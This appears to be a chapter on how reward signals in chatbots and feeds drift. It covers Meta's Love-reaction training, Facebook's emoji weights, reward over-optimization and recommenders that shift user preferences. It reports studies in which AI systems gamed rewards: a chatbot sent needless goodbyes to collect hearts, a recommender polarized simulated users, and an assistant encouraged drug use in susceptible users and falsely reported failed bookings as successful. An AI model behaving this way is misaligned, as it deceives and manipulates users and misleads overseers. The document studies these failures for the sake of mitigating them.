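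OpenAI traced a later and much less serious problem to a particular reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. A reward meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The words had also spread to answers without the personality, probably because OpenAI reused the model's own outputs in later training.

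The goblin case shows that a reward can change behavior well outside the setting its designers intended, so restricting a new signal to a small part of a product does not guarantee that its effects will stay there. The case is not evidence of what went wrong with GPT-4o. It was easier to investigate than GPT-4o's flattery, because a program can count mentions of goblins, but recognizing flattery takes judgment.

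### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

Meta has published a more controlled test, in which it changed the weight on one user signal and held the others fixed. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the company's chatbot, Meta AI, to earn more "Love" reactions. Users give one by pressing and holding a response and picking a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of responses. The researchers compared Love with thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and found that Love had the strongest positive correlation with whether new users were still active in their second week.

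The researchers trained a reward model on a million responses to predict whether a response would get a heart. They raised the share of examples with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough to learn from. It learned mostly about tone, was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals. But across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which Meta had trained to earn hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions in Meta's A/B tests.

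Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, with separate reward models based on annotators' judgments. The weight on Love was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the weights set the balance between separate tasks instead of combining into a score for one answer. Helpfulness's share of the total weight still fell, from 70% to 64% and then 54%.

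| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions in the A/B test | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In absolute terms, the aggressive version earned about 1,280 hearts per million prompts, compared with the baseline's 1,000 or so. The 95% confidence interval for the relative gain is 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and 0.7% to 19% for the moderate one. These intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one person can send many, so the real uncertainty is larger and the moderate version's gain could be due to chance.

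Han and colleagues describe the 28% gain as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but their own figures show losses in both. They put the aggressive version's loss of helpfulness at 16%, a percentage that means little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. The Bradley–Terry model, on which the helpfulness reward is based, gives a better sense of scale. If every answer's score fell by 0.25, raters would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. Although the researchers had found that Love and helpfulness were generally positively correlated, this evidently did not prevent helpfulness from falling once the model was trained to earn hearts.

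The model also learned to say unnecessary, affectionate goodbyes. People often leave a heart when a conversation ends, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get one. The aggressive version began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!" and repeatedly said goodbye when one person typed gibberish. Both versions trained on Love asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The researchers report visible exploitation of the reward only in the aggressive version, but more than half of the rise in "bye" had already occurred in the moderate one.

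They chose Love because it correlated with retention, but they report no effect on retention from the A/B test. A chatbot that keeps ending conversations could get more Love reactions and still give people less reason to return.

### Facebook's weights for emoji reactions

In 2017, about a year after adding "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" beside the like button, Facebook began to give these reactions more weight than likes in its feed. Digital Trends reported that the company considered a reaction a stronger sign that someone wanted to see similar posts. Internal documents later showed that each reaction counted as much as five likes, according to Nieman Lab (2021). One employee had asked at the time whether this would fill the feed with more controversial posts.

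The scheme grew in 2018, when Facebook reorganized its ranking around "meaningful social interactions". Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the weights from an internal note: 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction or a plain reshare, 15 for a reply to an event invitation and 30 for a substantial comment. The total also depended on how close the people were, and strangers' interactions counted 0.3 times as much. The team had a little over a month to choose the weights. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful, and Facebook tested several strengths of the new metric before launch.

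Likes counted for less under the new points, even though nobody reduced their weight. Suppose one post has 300 likes and another has 40 angry reactions and 5 long, furious comments. If only likes count, the first post ranks far higher. With the new points, a like is worth 1, an angry reaction 5 and a long comment 30, so the first post scores 300 and the second scores 40 × 5 + 5 × 30 = 350.

In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. By September 2020, the company had cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points and planned to cut it to zero from about October 1. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* gives a range of 0 to 2 points for reactions at that time. According to a planning document from July 2020, the team also asked its communications staff whether 0 or 0.5 points would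 be easier to defend in public.

After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, people saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before, according to Nieman Lab. This is stronger evidence than the earlier correlation, because Facebook changed the weight and measured what followed. But the company planned to adjust other reactions and filter out some comments at about the same time, so it is unclear from the published accounts how much of the improvement came from this change alone.

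Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to the common description of this episode as a decision to reward anger, because the fivefold weight applied to all the new emojis. Wolfe (2021) notes that people also used love about 11 billion times a week, against 429 million for anger. Both points are fair, and they help explain the mistake. A single weight covered reactions with very different meanings. An angry face could express dislike of the post itself, and in Myanmar people took "haha" on a serious post as an insult. Angry reactions were rare overall, but a rare signal can still decide the rank of the posts that attract most of it.

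The points also interfered with Facebook's attempts to limit harmful posts. The company cut these posts' scores by 50% to 90%, which worked on ordinary posts but failed on the highest-scoring ones because scores had no upper limit. An average post had a few hundred points, but a few had as many as a billion, and a post with a billion points would still have 100 million after a 90% cut.

The best weights also changed over time. Facebook's emphasis on interactions initially raised daily use and revenue, but by April 2018 it was reducing daily use among people with Android phones in India. By the end of September, Facebook had identified 11 countries where it combined the interaction metric with more video. In early 2019, its ranking team concluded that the metric no longer helped increase the number of sessions.

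Milli, Pierson and Garg tested whether they could find better weights. They ranked links shared on Facebook in 2017, using each month's data to set the weights for the next. Their rankings contained less misinformation and better news sources than rankings based on Facebook's five-to-one rule. However, they did not show their rankings to users. They also assumed that a "love" reaction showed that someone valued a link, and judged the other reactions by their correlation with it.

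### Telling the causes of drift apart

These systems drifted for at least three reasons, each with a different remedy. *Dilution* occurs when new signals reduce the influence of an older one that was preventing a problem, and it can happen even if the new signals remain accurate. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update mainly describes dilution. If dilution is the cause, increasing the old signal's weight to restore its former share should bring back the earlier behavior.

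*Over-optimization* can happen even with only one signal. Suppose an assistant can add warm sentences to its answers, and each one makes users more likely to give a heart.

| Warm sentences | Score for hearts | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 |

A combined score is a good guide to what users value only up to a point. Past that point, further optimization raises the score while the value to the user falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of human judgment. They trained other reward models to predict the large model's ratings, then optimized language models to score well on those predictions. Beyond some point, the predicted score can keep rising while the large model's score falls.

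Gao, Schulman and Hilton add that their setup leaves out another problem, the difference between the ratings people give and what they want. Meta's goodbyes are largely an example of this. The reward model correctly predicted that the new answers would earn more hearts. But people who gave a heart to a farewell did not necessarily want one in reply to every unclear message. A more accurate predictor of hearts would not have fixed that, and might have learned the link between "bye" and hearts even better.

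The third cause is that people respond to the reward, which changes what the signal measures. Metz describes a 2019 Facebook research note in which European political parties complained that the new ranking favored provocative posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. As parties write posts to provoke comments, a long comment thread becomes a poorer sign that a post is worth reading. This would happen even if Facebook stopped updating its model, because the posts have changed. A platform could detect this by checking whether posts with the same number of comments get worse survey answers than they used to. Changes in users' tastes and habits can affect the data in a similar way.

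A signal that was misleading from the start can look much like one that became misleading later. Some people probably used the angry face to express dislike before Facebook gave it any extra weight. If so, the weight was wrong from the first day, and the parties' response made the problem worse.

### Limits, floors and better tests

One remedy is to limit how far training can move a model from a reference version, as the penalty in DPO's derivation does. This helps because a reward model's scores are most reliable for outputs like those it was trained on. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that a reward can correlate well with true value on the reference model's outputs and still be arbitrarily wrong about outputs that model never produces.

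But the penalty measures how much the model changes, not whether the change is bad. Meta used one, and its chatbot still learned to say goodbye. The smallest possible charge for saying "bye" in 2.8% of responses instead of 0.72% is

0.028 × ln(0.028/0.0072) + 0.972 × ln(0.972/0.9928) = 0.017.

By comparison, the penalty for always giving an answer that the reference model gave half the time is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, or 40 times as large, even if the change is an improvement. A penalty strict enough to prevent the goodbyes could therefore prevent most useful learning too. It also preserves any faults the reference model has.

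Separate floors target dilution more directly. Instead of adding helpfulness, safety and Love together, developers can maximize one and require a minimum for each of the others:

maximize average Love, subject to average helpfulness ≥ b₁ and average safety ≥ b₂.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the general form of this problem. A common solution automatically raises an objective's weight while the objective is below its floor and lowers the weight once the objective is above it. In the business plan example, a rule that the chosen answer may lose no more than 0.10 on the main reward would exclude the flattering answer, no matter how many of the new signals it scored higher on. At Meta, a floor of 1.46 on helpfulness would have ruled out the aggressive version, and a limit of 11.4% on safety violations would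 have ruled out both versions.

Averages can hide serious failures. If 2% of conversations involve a person in crisis and helpfulness falls by one point in those alone, the overall average drops by only 0.02. Minimum scores for particular kinds of conversation would catch this, but only if the developers think of those kinds in advance.

A ceiling on the new signal is better suited to over-optimization. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses constraints to keep each reward within the range where it is still a useful guide, which would mean stopping at two warm sentences in the example above. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how to find the limit of that range by deliberately training too far and comparing the reward with a more trusted judge. Moskovitz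 and colleagues found that correlations between rewards shift this limit. A ceiling set for hearts alone may be too high once thumbs-ups also reward warmth, so developers would have to find the limit again whenever they add a signal.

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA recommend a simpler rule, giving an easy reward only when the answer has also passed a threshold on a harder one. In their experiments, this protected the priority objective better than raising its weight did. Han and colleagues suggest a similar rule for Meta's chatbot, in which Love counts only for answers that score high on helpfulness. A goodbye would still earn its reward at the end of a conversation but not in reply to a greeting.

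Changes that will be combined also need to be tested together. Three changes give eight possible versions, which a company might be able to compare, but ten give 1,024. With ten changes, the company can instead test 12 versions: one with none of the changes, one with all of them, and ten that each leave out one. If the full version behaves badly and leaving out any of several changes fixes it, as in the business plan example, the developers know that the problem comes from their combined effect. Each version of a chat assistant requires training a model, which is expensive, but a new version of a ranking formula often requires only changing some numbers.

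Such tests are not enough by themselves. OpenAI tested the combination used for GPT-4o and got good results because its tests did not measure sycophancy, the behavior that had gone wrong. A company therefore needs some measures that it keeps out of training, such as survey answers, expert ratings or a sycophancy test. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise recommends evaluating a finished system with human judgments that were not used to train it. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results look good, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

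A measure withheld from training becomes less reliable each time a company uses it to choose between versions. If engineers compare 20 equally good versions on a noisy survey and launch the one with the best result, the winner will on average appear nearly two standard errors better than it is. Repeating this for a year would select for whatever pleases the people who answer that survey, even though no model trained on their answers. Using one set of measures to choose a version and another to approve its launch would reduce the problem.

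## How a recommender can change the people it learns from

A company can keep a survey out of training and still be misled by the results if the feed has changed the people who answer. This problem differs from over-optimization, which can happen even when users don't change.

Suppose a feed shows someone a few shouting matches and the person finishes some of them. The system trains on those views and shows more shouting matches the next day. Seeing more of them may change what the person likes. Their later reactions, changed or not, become the next training data. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call a change that an algorithm causes in its own data *auto-induced distributional shift*. Such a shift can be welcome, as when an effective collision warning leaves fewer crashes in the data.

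### Three changes that look alike

If shouting matches make up a growing share of the videos someone finishes, the system may have detected a taste the person always had. Or the feed may have narrowed, so that the person rarely sees the repair lessons they would enjoy just as much. Or the person may have come to like shouting matches more. In the table, the feed shows 50 shouting matches and 50 repair lessons in the first month, and 90 shouting matches and 10 repair lessons in the sixth.

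| What happened | Chance of finishing a match / a lesson, month 1 | Same, month 6 | Matches as a share of finished videos, month 1 | Same, month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System learned a stable taste | 60% / 20% | 60% / 20% | 75% | 96% |
| Exposure narrowed | 40% / 40% | 40% / 40% | 50% | 90% |
| Taste changed | 40% / 40% | 60% / 20% | 50% | 96% |

The three cases differ in how likely the person is to finish each kind of video, but ordinary records don't show those chances. A feed picks the shouting matches it predicts this person will finish, so the person may finish a larger share of them merely because the picks have improved. To measure taste, a platform would have to show the person a random sample of both kinds of video each month. It would also need a comparison group with a different feed, because tastes change for many reasons unrelated to recommendations.

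*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment at Netflix in which researchers gave eight groups of about a million users each more recommendations from one category, such as films rather than series, and fewer from outside it. The researchers assigned users to groups at random, so a difference in viewing between the groups reflects exposure and not prior taste. To find out whether the extra exposure also changed taste, the researchers would have to return everyone to the same recommendations and check whether the groups still chose differently.

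Averages over all users can also mislead when people leave the service. If those who dislike shouting matches leave, the remaining users will like shouting matches more on average than the original group did, even though nobody's taste has changed.

### Why changing users can pay

Five claims together imply that a system trained for long-term reward has an incentive to make its users easier to please:

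1. The system earns reward from users' reactions, such as finished videos.
2. Those reactions depend on tastes and opinions that the system cannot observe directly.
3. What people see now affects their tastes and opinions later.
4. Some tastes bring in more reward than others.
5. Training credits a recommendation with rewards that arrive much later, and is thorough enough to find recommendations that pay off this way.

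An incentive here means only that a behavior would raise the reward. Nobody has to intend the result, and the system needs no concept of taste.

Suppose someone finishes 50% of repair lessons and 20% of shouting matches, but would finish 80% of shouting matches after seeing ten of them. In a feed of h lessons, they would finish 0.5h videos on average. In a feed of h shouting matches, they would finish 10 × 0.2 + 0.8 × (h − 10) = 0.8h − 6. The two are equal at 20 videos. Over 100 videos, they would finish 74 shouting matches or 50 lessons, so training that counts finished videos across all 100 will favor the shouting matches, which make the person more likely to finish later ones.

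The first two claims hold for nearly every feed. The third must be true to some extent, since people acquire tastes from what they watch, but the size of the effect remains an empirical question. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for the fourth. A platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones.

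An engineer can make the fifth claim false more easily than the others. A model trained only on a person's next reaction isn't rewarded for what that person will like next month, so its training doesn't seem to favor changing anyone.

### How selection can reward influence

Krueger and colleagues tested whether counting only immediate rewards is enough. In one experiment, an agent chooses in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in that round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent trained only on the current round's reward should therefore always defect, and with ordinary training the agents almost always did.

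The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a model in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Copies that had cooperated in earlier rounds had higher rewards when they were compared, so they were less likely to be replaced. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each copy's training still counted only the current round's reward. In a separate test without this selection, agents trained with a common method called Q-learning cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. These agents tended to repeat their last action, so cooperation and high rewards appeared together in their data.

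Krueger and colleagues also built a small simulated news service. Showing a topic in the top position made users more interested in it, and users whose interests matched the top article came back more often. When the recommender learned to predict clicks with population-based training, its accuracy rose faster, users' interests moved faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The extra drift appeared only in models that were right more than 60% of the time. The researchers built drift into the simulation, so the experiment tests how much the training method increases it, not whether real readers change this way.

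Their remedy was to move each copy to a different environment after every step, so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news service.

Platforms make a similar selection when they compare versions of a feed in long A/B tests and keep the one with the best retention. Each version serves the same users throughout the test, so a version that made its users easier to please would get credit for any resulting gain in retention. The selection could therefore favor changing users even if the ranking model predicted only the next click, though nobody has shown that this happens in practice.

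### A simulated recommender that polarizes its users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines *user tampering* as using recommendations to change people's opinions in order to increase later engagement. It traces tampering to a causal path from a recommendation to the user's opinions, then to later clicks, and finally to the reward. The system cannot observe the opinions, so it may not distinguish between two students who clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest and the other because friends appear in the photographs.

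A path of this kind makes user tampering possible if changing the user's opinions would raise the reward. To test whether a system tampers, Kasirzadeh and Evans compare its recommendations with those it would make if it had been trained the same way in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. If any recommendation differs, the system exploits user tampering. The test is clear, but the recommendations for comparison can only come from a simulation.

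Their simulation has five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and three news sources. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a 75% chance. The researchers based this rule loosely on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization. They used Q-learning to train a recommender to get as many clicks as possible from 30 recommendations.

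For left-wing users, the trained recommender showed centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on. It then showed left-wing articles for the second half, when the users had become more likely to click on them. It followed the same pattern for right-wing users, with left and right swapped, and showed the centrist user centrist articles. The same three phases appeared with partisan users it had not been trained on.

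A much simpler recommender earned similar rewards by choosing sources at random for the first third of the session and then repeating whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy even though a mostly harmless one did about as well. It also suggests that, at least in this simulation, a platform could have given up the manipulation and lost little reward.

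One proposed fix is to reward the system for the engagement that a fixed model of the user's preferences predicts, instead of the engagement it actually gets. The system would then get no reward for changing the user. But the fixed model would go out of date, and someone who became interested in politics for their own reasons would still see little of it.

### Predicting and penalizing changes in taste

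Carroll, Dragan and their coauthors propose that a platform estimate, before deploying a new recommender, how it would change users.

The method starts with records of what people saw and chose. A neural network learns to estimate each person's current preferences from their history, and a separate formula predicts choices from those preferences. The platform then simulates the new recommender. At each step, it generates a list of items, predicts the person's choice, adds that choice to the history and estimates the preferences again.

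The researchers use two sets of preferences to decide which changes are acceptable: the ones people started with and the ones they would have developed with random recommendations. The second set roughly approximates how people would have changed without a recommender's influence. The penalized recommender earns reward for engagement as usual, and also for choosing items that people would have valued under both sets of preferences.

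The researchers tested this on simulated users whose choices were more predictable when they had certain preferences, so a recommender did better by shifting users toward those preferences. The table shows the total value of the chosen items by each standard.

| Preferences used to value the items | Next step only | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the user had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
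| Those the user started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those the user would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored highest when judged by the preferences it had helped to create, but its items had no value when judged by users' original preferences. The recommender that looked only one step ahead also changed its users, though less. The penalty removed most of the damage but reduced engagement by about 30% compared with the unpenalized long-term system, a larger reduction than the "slight" one the paper describes. Engagement was only about 8% lower than with the one-step recommender.

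The penalty worked nearly as well when the researchers trained recommenders on their learned model of users instead of on the simulated users. But the learned model overestimated the unpenalized long-term recommender, giving it a value of 2.05 by the random-recommendation standard when the true value was −1.09. It ranked the recommenders in the right order, so a platform could use it to choose between them, but not to conclude that one was safe.

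Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may change in more complicated ways and that the method depends on assumptions about how people choose. Choosing the reference points also involves a value judgment, because random recommendations influence people too, and someone might reasonably prefer the tastes they acquired from a good recommender.

### Whose judgment counts

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose evaluation of the same event depends on their current state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change that state. If no course of action is best by the standards of every state the person could reach, the mathematics alone does not determine what the system should do.

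Suppose a feed shows opera every evening to someone who dislikes it, and after three evenings they begin to enjoy it. An evening of opera is worth −1 to them before the change and +1 after it, an ordinary evening is always worth 0, and their taste would not have changed without the feed. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, and the table applies each one to a choice between ten evenings of opera and ten ordinary evenings.

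| Rule for judging the ten evenings | Value of opera | Show it? |
|---|---|---|
| The person as they are each evening | −3 + 7 = +4 | Yes |
| The person at the end | +10 | Yes |
| The person at the start | −10 | No |
| The person as they would have been without the feed | −10 | No |
| The person as they are each evening, with no change in taste allowed | Ruled out | No |
| The person now, counting only the next evening | −1 | No |
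| One state of mind chosen in advance as the right judge | −10 or +10 | Depends on the choice |
| Every state of mind must find it at least as good as doing nothing | −10 and +10 | No |

The same example works with videos that provoke outrage instead of opera. The person dislikes them at first, comes to enjoy them after three evenings, and wants more. Every number stays the same, so every rule gives the same result. Yet many people would welcome a new taste for opera and object to a new taste for outrage. Carroll and colleagues point out more generally that retelling a story without changing its mathematical structure can reverse people's intuitions about it.

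Judging recommendations by a person's earlier preferences would prevent both changes, but it can also go badly wrong. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Judging by the person's later preferences instead rewards the system for giving people whichever preferences are easiest to satisfy. Counting only the next evening doesn't reliably help either, because a rule that ignores later evenings would recommend clickbait, which appeals immediately but loses people's trust later.

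Only facts that the table leaves out can distinguish the opera case from the outrage case. The person may have asked for help learning to like opera, in which case their earlier self wanted the change. Carroll and colleagues note that their model cannot directly express people's preferences about their own future preferences. How the change happened also matters. Someone who learns to follow the music can explain what they now hear in it, but someone provoked by a feed every night for a week may be unable to say why they want more. Outrage can also harm its targets, and none of the eight rules includes their interests.

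These facts do not always make the change toward opera the better one. A person might become angry because the videos taught them about a real injustice, and be right to value what they learned. Another might come to enjoy opera only because the feed had hidden everything else. The best practical test is probably whether the person would accept the change, both before and after it, if they knew how it came about. The test is imperfect, since someone who has become a conspiracy theorist may approve of how it happened, but including the person's view from before the change makes it harder for the system to pass by changing people until they approve.

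### Learning to treat susceptible users differently

A system can also exploit weaknesses that people already have. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chat assistants to earn thumbs-ups from simulated users. They started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that already had safety training. In each round, the model held conversations, another language model rated its answers as a user might, and further training made highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

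The researchers used another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to generate 128,000 opening situations of four kinds. In some, users described a harmful urge, such as a wish to take drugs again, and rewarded the assistant for encouraging it. In others, a booking failed with an error that users did not see, and they gave poor ratings if the assistant told them about the failure. The assistant learned to encourage the harmful behavior and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to play down the risks of actions users were considering. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training, and larger models from another family learned similar ones.

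Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users giving such rewards. The descriptions of users included hints about their character, and the hints about the susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the assistant. The trained model encouraged harmful behavior in these users and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The result did not depend on the hints mentioning gullibility.

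Just 20 users in 1,000 can have this effect because the model can tell them apart from the other 980. If it had to treat everyone alike, encouraging drug use would lose more approval from the 980 than it gained from the 20. Instead, it can encourage drug use only with the 20, gaining their approval without lowering its ratings from the rest. Ordinary recommenders have much richer information for telling people apart, since personalization depends on it. The risk is lower with paid raters, because a model usually has no information about the person rating it.

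When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the tests did not reveal the problem. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of making the booking.

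Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons, and they chose situations where manipulation would be rewarded. Their experiments show what training can produce if some people give such feedback, but they don't measure how many people do.

### Experiments with real people

The strongest test of short exposure to slanted recommendations found little effect on political opinions. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, people answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage and returned a week later to watch up to five videos. After each video, the site offered four more, based on YouTube's real recommendations. In the slanted version, three of the four took the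 same side as the video just watched, compared with two in the balanced version.

The slanted version changed what people watched and how long they stayed but had no substantial effect on their opinions. *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, a summary from the researchers' lab, CSSLab, reports that people watched for 23 minutes on average and that conservatives moved slightly to the right. The fourth experiment assigned people video sequences that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increasingly extreme sequences did not make people's views more extreme.

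In terms of the three explanations above, Liu and colleagues found a change in exposure without much change in opinion. But they measured views on policy, not taste in videos, and someone may come to enjoy videos about gun control without changing their mind about it. They also stress that they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on small, susceptible groups. If the slanted feed had moved 2% of viewers by one standard deviation, the average would have moved by 0.02 standard deviations. Even a single comparison of all 8,883 people, split into two equal groups, would have had a standard error of about 0.021, too large to distinguish this effect from zero.

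Other research on YouTube suggests that people's own choices account for much of what they see. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes a researcher who found that following the recommendations at random would probably lead to less radical content than people usually watch. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which automated accounts with a history of extremist viewing switched to moderate videos, and YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting that history.

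A longer experiment on X did find a change in opinions. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed engaged more and became more conservative in their political priorities and in their views on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. They did not become more likely to call themselves Republicans.

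Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Bocconi University's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics Right* explains that the algorithm promoted conservative posts, and that people who saw them began following conservative activists. They kept seeing those activists' posts after switching to the chronological feed. This may also explain why earlier experiments that switched off the algorithms on Meta's platforms found no political effects, since participants had already used the algorithmic feed.

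The X experiment supports the claim that a feed can change at least some of people's opinions. It does not show that X gained from the change or that X's training rewarded it. The full argument about long-term reward still depends on simulations.

### Whether more kinds of feedback help

In this experiment, the algorithm influenced whom people followed on X, even though a follow is a deliberate choice that platforms treat as good evidence of what someone wants. Adding a more deliberate signal therefore does not necessarily stop a recommender from learning from behavior it has influenced.

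How much a new signal helps depends on whether it changes along with the person's habits. In the earlier example, the shouting matches overtook the repair lessons after 20 videos. Suppose the platform also counts favorable survey answers, with the same weight as finished videos. The person would give a favorable answer to 70% of lessons and, at first, to 10% of shouting matches. The survey will help less if that 10% rises as the person gets used to shouting matches.

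| Favorable answers to shouting matches after the change | When changing the person starts to pay |
|---|---|
| 10% (they watch more but still say they don't want them) | Never |
| 50% | After 100 videos |
| 90% (their answers follow their habits) | After 28 videos |

The survey removes the recommender's incentive to change people if they keep saying that they don't want the videos they have become used to watching. If their answers follow their habits, the survey only delays the point at which changing people benefits the system, and a system trained over a long enough period will still reach it. Answers about whether someone will come back are especially likely to follow habit.

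Each new signal also gives the system something else to influence. When Kasirzadeh and Evans extend their causal model to a reward that includes reading time as well as clicks, they have to add a second hidden set of user characteristics, which recommendations can also change. This set overlaps with the first, so the danger does not double, but the system may now earn reward by changing people in some ways that increase their reading time but not their clicks.

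The most useful signals to add are those the feed cannot easily change. Ratings from people who don't use the feed are one example, although they can't reveal an individual user's taste. A dated written request is another, because it records what the person wanted before months of recommendations. If someone asked for repair lessons in March and now mainly watches shouting matches, the platform could show them both facts and ask which they would like the feed to follow. They would still answer according to their current preferences, but with a reminder of what they wanted before.

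## Does richer feedback give better results?

A platform that shows people their own earlier requests has more feedback to work with than one that only counts views. Whether this gives them a better feed depends on the definition of "better", and people who test recommender systems use at least five.

### Five meanings of "better"

| Meaning | Usual measure | How the measure can improve without helping the user |
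|---|---|---|
| More accurate predictions | How often the model predicts a choice hidden from it | It gets better at finding fights that the person regrets watching |
| Higher survey scores | Share of favorable answers | Dissatisfied people stop answering |
| Higher retention | Sessions, or days on which the person opens the app | The person's habit grows stronger |
| Less harmful content | Views of posts that reviewers or classifiers label as harmful | The filter also removes useful posts on the same subjects |
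| Greater well-being | Questions about mood or life as a whole | People who feel worse leave before the final survey |

A change to a recommender system can increase engagement and still fail at its purpose. In the spring of 2022, a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users tried to persuade people to go to bed by having 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late. For about a week, it raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, until each had received one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

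Luo and colleagues think the feed had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have watched. Their reactions to the reminders revealed this, and the system then kept showing them more celebrity videos. The campaign backfired as a way to promote sleep, but it helped match videos to people's tastes, and the researchers suggest that platforms could use similar campaigns to discover hidden tastes. The effect is surprisingly large, since only 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

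A recommender for job seekers has a clearer purpose, but ranking jobs by the obvious measures still doesn't serve it well. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, which reports two randomized experiments with the French public employment service, argues that the best ranking combines how much a worker would gain from a job with the chance that an application succeeds. Suppose a dream job is worth 10 to someone with a 5% chance of getting it, a decent job is worth 4 with a 30% chance, and a dull job is worth 1 with a 60% chance. Multiplying worth by chance gives 0.5, 1.2 and 0.6, so the decent job should come first. Ranking by desire alone would put the dream job first, and ranking by chance alone would put the dull one first. Ranking by what people apply for is generally wrong too, for example if they overestimate their chances.

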